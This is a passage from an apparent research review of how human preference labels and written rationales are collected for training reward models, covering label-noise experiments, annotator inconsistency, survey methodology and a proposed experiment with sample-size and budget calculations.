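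These results apply to cleaned-up reasons. The cleanup would probably have removed "It felt more trustworthy" but kept "response A never names the product," because anyone can check it. The experiment did not require that point to be the reason the annotator preferred B.

#### Do the reasons have to come from people?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, obtained similar benefits with reasons written mostly by AI. For datasets without written reasons, they told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and asked it to explain why. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Gemini combined several annotators' reasons into one. The reasons Gemini wrote from scratch could reflect why a person chose a response only by luck, because the model knew nothing about the person.

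A reward model trained with these reasons picked the winner more often than one trained on verdicts alone on one dataset (92.0% instead of 88.1%) and slightly more often on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (76.3% instead of 75.5%). On a third dataset, both scored 65.7%. Its critiques improved more than its accuracy. On *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Gemini judged that 29% of its correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 47% for the other model. A chatbot trained with it averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the other model. With a smaller reward model, the chatbot's average also improved, but its score for following instructions fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

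Gemini wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether other models' critiques matched them, so "the wrong reason" may sometimes mean a reason that Gemini wouldn't have given. Lai and colleagues accept that a choice can have several valid explanations, but they think this rarely matters because the strongest models' critiques mostly match the reference reasons. However, those models could be missing the same things as Gemini.

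Training may not require reference reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a critique is valid and supports its own verdict. When a model reaches the right verdict several times, the method pairs its stronger and weaker justifications for training. The method outperformed other generative judges in tests on two model families.

**Training on reasons doesn't always improve accuracy.** In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to write a reason before its answer on 18 tasks, using reasons from GPT-3.5 that had led to correct answers. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The losses were mostly on easier tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive. None of the tasks used preference data and the models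 are old, but training on reasons could also lower accuracy on comparisons that people make at a glance.

### From reasons to written criteria

A project can also turn reasons into rules that a person or model applies to new cases. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) compared AI-written explanations with human ones by having a model mark which criteria on a list each explanation met. The human explanations and the AI explanations that matched their pattern became the preferred responses in training pairs, and the other AI explanations became the rejected ones.

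Detailed rules improve some judgements but not others. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) removed the detailed rules and borderline cases from instructions for AI annotators, leaving short definitions and one example. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did clearly worse on five of nine labels. But for the label "serious", three models did slightly better without the rules, perhaps because the rules were ambiguous or too strict.

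Unfaithful reasons are a particular problem here if the criteria are meant to describe what annotators value. If annotators write "accuracy" but choose by length, the criteria will favor accuracy, and a model that follows them will make choices that differ from many of the recorded ones. A developer who wants accurate chatbots may be happy with that, but should not then present the criteria as a summary of people's preferences.

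### When the recorded choices are wrong

A flaw in the choice itself does affect an ordinary reward model. To measure the damage, Wu reversed the winner in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For a small model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a model with two billion parameters, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy changed much less, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

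Part of this result follows from how the model works. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer response A to response B, and $s$ the share of labels that get reversed. The share of labels favouring A is then

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

If 90% of people prefer A and 16.3% of labels are reversed, 77% of the labels will favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits these labels nearly halves, from 2.20 to 1.21. A reward model that learned perfectly from the altered data would show the same drop but still rank A first, so its accuracy would not change. The smaller margin correctly reflects that the labels are less reliable.

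The label errors still did harm. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and, for each prompt, selected the response that each reward model scored highest. According to a reward model trained on the original data, the selected responses' advantage over randomly chosen ones shrank as more labels were reversed. At 50% the advantage disappeared, although the corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. Errors also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

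#### Close calls

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the clearest or the closest pairs. Reversing the clearest pairs produced a small model that ranked a different response higher than the original did in 23% of test pairs. This rose to 40% when Wu reversed the closest pairs instead, almost as high as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random (44%). Wu considers this worrying because annotators are probably least reliable when two responses are close.

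But Wu reversed all the closest pairs, while annotators who guess would get about half of them right. Wu's reversals are more like forced choices in which annotators all rely on the same irrelevant feature, such as length, and so get most of the close pairs wrong.

#### Why a swapped label is not a bad rationale

The swaps in Wu's human study affected people's explanations, not their recorded choices, so that study and this experiment together do not show that most preference labels are worthless.

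A bad rationale can also accompany a good label, as the Zuma example shows. A generative reward model trained on such rationales could learn to pick the right responses for the wrong reasons. Wu's reversed labels, by contrast, record the wrong winner and contain no reasons. A researcher could measure the harm from bad rationales directly by keeping every label and replacing some of the reasons with ones that don't fit.

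### Unstable answers: noise or minority views?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators have no real preference to report. In the PRISM dataset, one person saw the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The person rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

They also found that wording affected some ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 points in 17%.

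Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They split PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people and recorded whether the majority rated it above 50, the threshold for "harmful". They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

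That figure is probably too high for filtering alone. In the detailed results, 17 labels changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The headline figure appears to add the two groups together. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some labels, especially for prompts with an average rating near 50, but the researchers do not report such a comparison.

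It's also unclear what the filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from random groups of that person's ratings. An annotator could score badly without changing their mind. For example, someone who thinks that finding a celebrity's birthday is harmless but finding a former partner's address is dangerous would have good reason to give very different ratings within the privacy theme.

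The less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. There are at least two explanations:

- **They had different values.** People who think that harm depends on the details may rate many requests as harmless and a few as very harmful. Filtering them out would remove a more permissive view and make the remaining annotators look more united than people really are.
- **They were answering carelessly.** Random ratings average about 50. If careful annotators rate most prompts above that, careless ones will seem permissive even if they have no permissive views.

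Demographic and political characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably does not remove one social group. It could still remove a minority opinion held across many groups. *PluriHarms* (2026), the study that collected the ratings, found that predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than those based on consensus, so some of the disagreement must reflect lasting differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

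Asking the same person the same question again would separate these explanations better than examining variation within a theme. Written reasons could also help, since an annotator who explains that a birthday is public but an address could lead to stalking has given some evidence of a consistent view. Reasons can also reveal that annotators interpret a question differently, which repeating the question would miss. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently while judging different things.

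### Inferring reasons from choices

Researchers can look for patterns in what annotators choose instead of asking them for reasons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network learned to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four applied to a typical pair. A language model read examples of each feature and gave it a label, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

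This can reveal preferences that annotators might not mention. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often chose unsafe replies over correct refusals. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of those annotators were politically centre or left of centre, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to avoid sustainability everywhere.

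Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, which includes written explanations, and had a language model check whether each explanation matched any of the features that applied to that pair. The explanation matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that did not apply.

This is mildly encouraging for written reasons, but it doesn't mean that 60% of them are faithful. The features describe how two responses differ, whether or not the difference influenced anyone. A match therefore shows that the annotator mentioned a real difference, which is roughly what Lipton's rule requires of a good answer, but it doesn't show that the difference decided the choice. A mismatch doesn't prove that the reason was false either, because four short labels can't cover everything a person might notice.

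The inferred reasons are uncertain too. Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. If responses with headings also tend to be better organised, the method might attribute a preference for good organisation to the headings. The method also describes tendencies across a dataset, so it can't show why one annotator made a particular choice.

Developers can still act on the patterns. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal. A reward model trained on the relabeled data got 46.2% of safety questions right, up from 8.9% (guessing would get 25%), and did no worse on other questions. Many of the annotators presumably did prefer the unsafe reply, so the improvement came from overruling them rather than from understanding them better.

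The method is weakest on questions with objectively correct answers, where annotators' own reasons are often most useful. Movva and colleagues excluded these questions because their numerical summaries of the text are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true. Given the two answers about South Africa's president, the method might detect that the winning answer was more cautious, but it would probably not detect that the losing one named the wrong person.

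## How could a feedback study be designed to get reliable reasons?

A reason that suits one project may be useless to another, so designers should begin by deciding what they want from their annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence that the designers lack, about facts or what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, as a representative group whose decisions the designers agree to follow even when the designers would have decided differently.

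Coyne works out how each role affects the selection, instruction and checking of annotators, and how to combine their answers. Coyne does not discuss written reasons or the place where people work, but the argument extends to both:

| Role | Example | Offered reasons | Setting | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | A list based on company policy is fine, even before the choice | Training, with a supervisor to answer questions | A mistake to correct |
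| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose right? | After the choice, with a request for the passage or source | Quiet, with time to look things up | A sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | After the choice, and separate from people's own words | Private, so that nobody performs for a supervisor | Part of the finding, to report as percentages |
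| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election? | Only from a list the developer did not write | Independent of the developer's staff | Something to settle by a fair rule, such as a vote |

A project that mixes these roles can undermine its own purpose, for instance by removing annotators who disagree with the designers and then presenting the remaining answers as public opinion. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI asked annotators for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If annotators read it differently, their reasons would be hard to compare too.

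Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality a developer cares about. In the South African example, a single click covers both a fact (who is president) and a matter of taste (whether to add advice about checking sources). A project could instead ask "Which is more accurate?" and "Which would you rather receive?" This takes longer, and someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. Coyne accepts this but replies that a single overall score also combines these qualities, with weights nobody chose.

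### Treating annotation as a survey

Once a project's purpose is clear, survey research can help with the details. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling data is much like filling in a web survey, and that AI researchers seldom use what survey researchers have learned about the mistakes people make.

Their best example is an experiment by Kern and colleagues on tweets. Some annotators marked hate speech and offensive language on one screen, while others marked each on a separate screen. Separate screens led annotators to report more of both, and models trained on those labels performed better. Survey researchers would have expected the difference in labels, since people also report more when they answer yes or no to each item than when they tick items on a list.

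Survey research has found that some respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" leads to extra questions. Annotators could similarly learn to declare ties if they had to explain every preference but not ties.

Many of Eckman and colleagues' recommendations are still hypotheses about labelling. The goals also differ, since surveys estimate what a population thinks, while training data should help a model predict answers to new cases. But who takes part matters for both. A cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be especially keen to label photos of them, and quicker to see violations. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) found in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that projects collecting human feedback for chatbots still fall short of survey standards, including in how they define the population they want to represent.

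### Can a better question also steer people?

A learning algorithm has to assume some link between what people value and what they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit that assumption, whereas survey researchers usually try to avoid influencing answers.

Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a grid game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A path can be judged by the points it collects or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision in both cases.

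| Change | People per group | More choices based on points? | More choices based on regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not clearly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to count points, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to consider regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected results, but this wording significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

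The new choices usually helped the algorithm learn what the game rewarded, but it learned comparatively poorly from people trained to count points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training had no effect on regret in the new game because the calculation tired people out. The groups were also very small, with nine or ten people each. Each person made about 50 choices, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

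The lesson that a few words can change which standard people apply carries over to ordinary chatbot comparisons, but the particular results don't, because the competing assumptions lead to much the same predictions when people judge a single reply.

**Steering clarifies a judgement when it helps people apply standards they already hold.** In the game, the researchers had taught everyone the same point values, so they could change how people used those values without changing the values themselves. Poems have no such score, so steering people's judgements of them could change what they value. Asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" makes a vague question clearer, but asking "Which answer shows proper caution?" tells people to value caution. Even in the game, people tended to judge by regret before any steering, so training them to count points suited one algorithm more than it suited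 their own way of judging.

Dictating the standard is acceptable when annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement. If their job is to provide evidence of their own preferences, the project itself creates their agreement by dictating the standard. Greater consistency doesn't show that annotators are reporting their own preferences, because a rigid rule also makes people consistent. A better check would be to ask a few annotators both questions, show them where their answers differ, and ask which answer they stand by. The same check is needed for AXLE, the conversation that prepared workers to rate posts, because it raised their harm ratings.

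### A protocol for comparing two responses

The following protocol is for studying what users prefer. The individual steps have some support, but the full sequence is a proposal that still needs testing.

1. **The annotator chooses a response or declares a tie.** The sides are random, and "can't tell" and "both are bad" are separate buttons. The risk of overuse seems small, since fewer than 3% of annotators' answers were "don't know" when one labelling experiment offered it. Every verdict leads to a request for a reason, so a tie saves no work.

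2. **The annotator writes a reason without help.** The box is on a new page, since Luebker lost answers by putting it beside the main question. Both responses stay visible, with the chosen one marked, and the page asks, "What about these two responses led to your choice?" Anyone who leaves the box empty gets one polite reminder and can then move on. Hadler's timings suggest that this step adds about 30 seconds, and somebody must also read the replies.

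3. **The annotator sees a list of possible reasons in random order.** The list comes from a pilot and includes unflattering reasons, such as "it was longer". It asks for a yes or no to each and occasionally includes a reason that is false of both responses. This takes perhaps another 20 seconds. The larger cost is that people remember the list, so only the first reason they write is completely unaided.

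4. **The annotator can add to the reason, correct it or leave it alone.** They can also change their choice, as they could in PrivacyAlign. The cost is that a revision may replace the real reason with a more respectable one.

5. **The project keeps both versions.** It also keeps the ticks, the order of the list and the time spent on each page. Storage costs almost nothing, but the project must tell annotators what it records and decide in advance which version to use for what.

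Suppose the annotator who likes long, careful-sounding answers picks the Ramaphosa response and writes, "It sounded more careful." After seeing the list, they add, "It was also longer and more accurate." Length influenced the choice and accuracy did not, but the record shows only that the annotator added both reasons after the project suggested them. A developer studying what influences annotators should rely mainly on the first version, while one looking for errors in the responses may get more from the second.

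### An experiment to test it

The experiment would vary three things independently, which makes eight groups:

- **Offered reasons.** After writing a reason, half the participants see the list and can revise what they wrote. The others get the same chance to revise but no list. Without this comparison, an improvement might come from the second look alone.
- **Setting.** Half work in a quiet room with a supervisor, who can explain the task but must not suggest reasons. The others work at home on a computer.
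- **Compulsion.** Half must write something before they can continue. The others can leave the box empty after one reminder. Both groups may write "I can't say why".

Every participant must give a verdict, which can be a tie. Researchers should assign participants to groups only after they have agreed to take part in either setting and booked a time. Otherwise the in-person group would tend to attract people who live nearby and have free afternoons. Some people will still not turn up, so the researchers need to report the number of no-shows in each group.

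Each participant compares 20 pairs of short responses in an hour. One person from each of the eight groups judges the same 20 pairs, and the next eight people get a new set, so that the groups are comparable. A week later, everyone makes 20 more comparisons at home, without giving reasons. Ten repeat earlier pairs with the sides swapped, and ten are new. The second session is the same for everyone, so differences between the groups should come from the first.

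#### Looking beyond readable replies

Coders would still score the reasons for interpretability and specificity, without knowing which group wrote them. Neither score measures faithfulness, so the experiment also needs other outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Whether people give the same verdict a week later | Someone who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent |
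| Later choices | Whether a reader can predict the ten new choices from the person's reasons | People may choose later to match what they wrote |
| A known influence | Whether reasons mention a feature that the researchers added at random | It describes groups, not individuals |
| Reward-model accuracy | Whether a model trained on the data predicts new people's judgements | Reasons can help a model without being faithful |

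**Repeat consistency** has been measured before. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called that response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were. They repeated their exact overall rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases, even though the researchers had reversed the order of the responses.

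This inconsistency also limits how accurate any reward model can be. If people repeat their choices 74% of the time, a model that always predicted their usual choice would be right roughly 74% to 85% of the time. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences from people it had not trained on, so it may have been closer to the limit than it seems from the score.

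Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every comparison would cost too much, so they suggest repeating a small share. Nobody yet knows how small that share can be.

**Predicting later choices** adapts a method from Morris and colleagues, who showed outside observers all of a person's choices and paid them to work out how that person had decided. The people who made the choices described their decisions more accurately than the observers did, which suggests that they knew something their choices did not reveal. In a feedback study, three readers would predict a participant's later choices. The first would see only the participant's earlier choices, the second would also see the participant's reasons, and the third would see the same choices with reasons from someone else who made the same choices. The reasons are informative about the participant only if the second reader predicts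 better than both of the others.

The most direct way to test whether people's stated reasons reflect what influenced their choices is to introduce a known influence. For half the people judging a response, researchers could add a sentence to it that advises checking recent sources. If the advice made 20% more people choose that response but only 2% mentioned it, the stated reasons would be missing most of its effect.

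The researchers would train three reward models: one on choices alone, one on choices with their reasons, and one on the same choices with mismatched reasons. If the second and third models did equally well, the content of the reasons would not explain any improvement over the first. The researchers would test the models on 300 new pairs, each judged by five new people. This test could detect only large differences, because each model's accuracy would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

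### How many people would it need?

The calculation uses repeat consistency as the main outcome. Suppose it is 68% without a given change, and the smallest improvement worth paying for is eight percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With $p_1 = 0.68$ and $p_2 = 0.76$, the comparison needs 490 repeated judgements on each side.

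That would be enough if every judgement came from a different person, but each participant supplies ten, and some people are more consistent than others. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction of multiplying the sample size by $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's judgements are. If $\rho$ is 0.10, the multiplier is 1.9, so each side needs 931 judgements from 94 people. If a fifth of participants don't return, the experiment needs to recruit 235 people, or 240 to fill eight equal groups of 30.

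The answer depends heavily on $\rho$, which a pilot should estimate. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20, but those values are usually for people in the same group. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial* assumed 0.5 for repeated measurements of the same child.

| $\rho$ | Multiplier | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 184 |
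| 0.10 | 1.90 | 240 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 352 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 680 |

The design needs relatively few participants because each one helps to test all three changes. To test the list, for example, researchers compare the 120 people who saw it with the 120 who did not, whatever their setting. But running three tests makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for that with a stricter significance threshold would raise the total from 240 participants to about 320.

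**The experiment could not show whether the changes work differently in combination.** For example, supervision might make a list unnecessary. Detecting that the list helped by eight points more in one setting than in the other would take four times as many people, or 960. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to choose in advance between measuring each change separately and testing how the changes combine, because a trial can't do both well. It also recommends reporting any sign that one change alters the effect of another, since a list that helped at home and did harm in the room could appear to have no effect on average.

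### What would it cost?

The budget sets participant pay at $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends at least $12 and adds a fee of one third for universities. The budget assumes recruiting people locally costs the same. The other rates are rough guesses, and the total leaves out the pilot, taxes and the researchers' own time.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
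|---|---|---|
| First session | 240 people × 1 hour × $14 | $3,360 |
| Second session | 192 people × 30 minutes × $14 an hour | $1,344 |
| Readers who predict choices | 144 hours × $14 | $2,016 |
| New judgements for testing reward models | 37.5 hours × $14 | $525 |
| Recruitment | One third of the above | $2,415 |
| Travel to the room | 120 people × $15 | $1,800 |
| Supervisor and room | 30 sessions of four people × 1.5 hours × $60 | $2,700 |
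| Coding the reasons | 100 hours × $25 | $2,500 |
| Training reward models | | $500 |
| **Total** | | **$17,160** |

A first session costs about $19 per person at home and $56 in the room, so supervision would have to improve the reasons a good deal to be worth three times the price. A project that could never afford supervision on a large scale should run the whole experiment online, which would save $4,500 and leave just as many people to test the list and the compulsory box.
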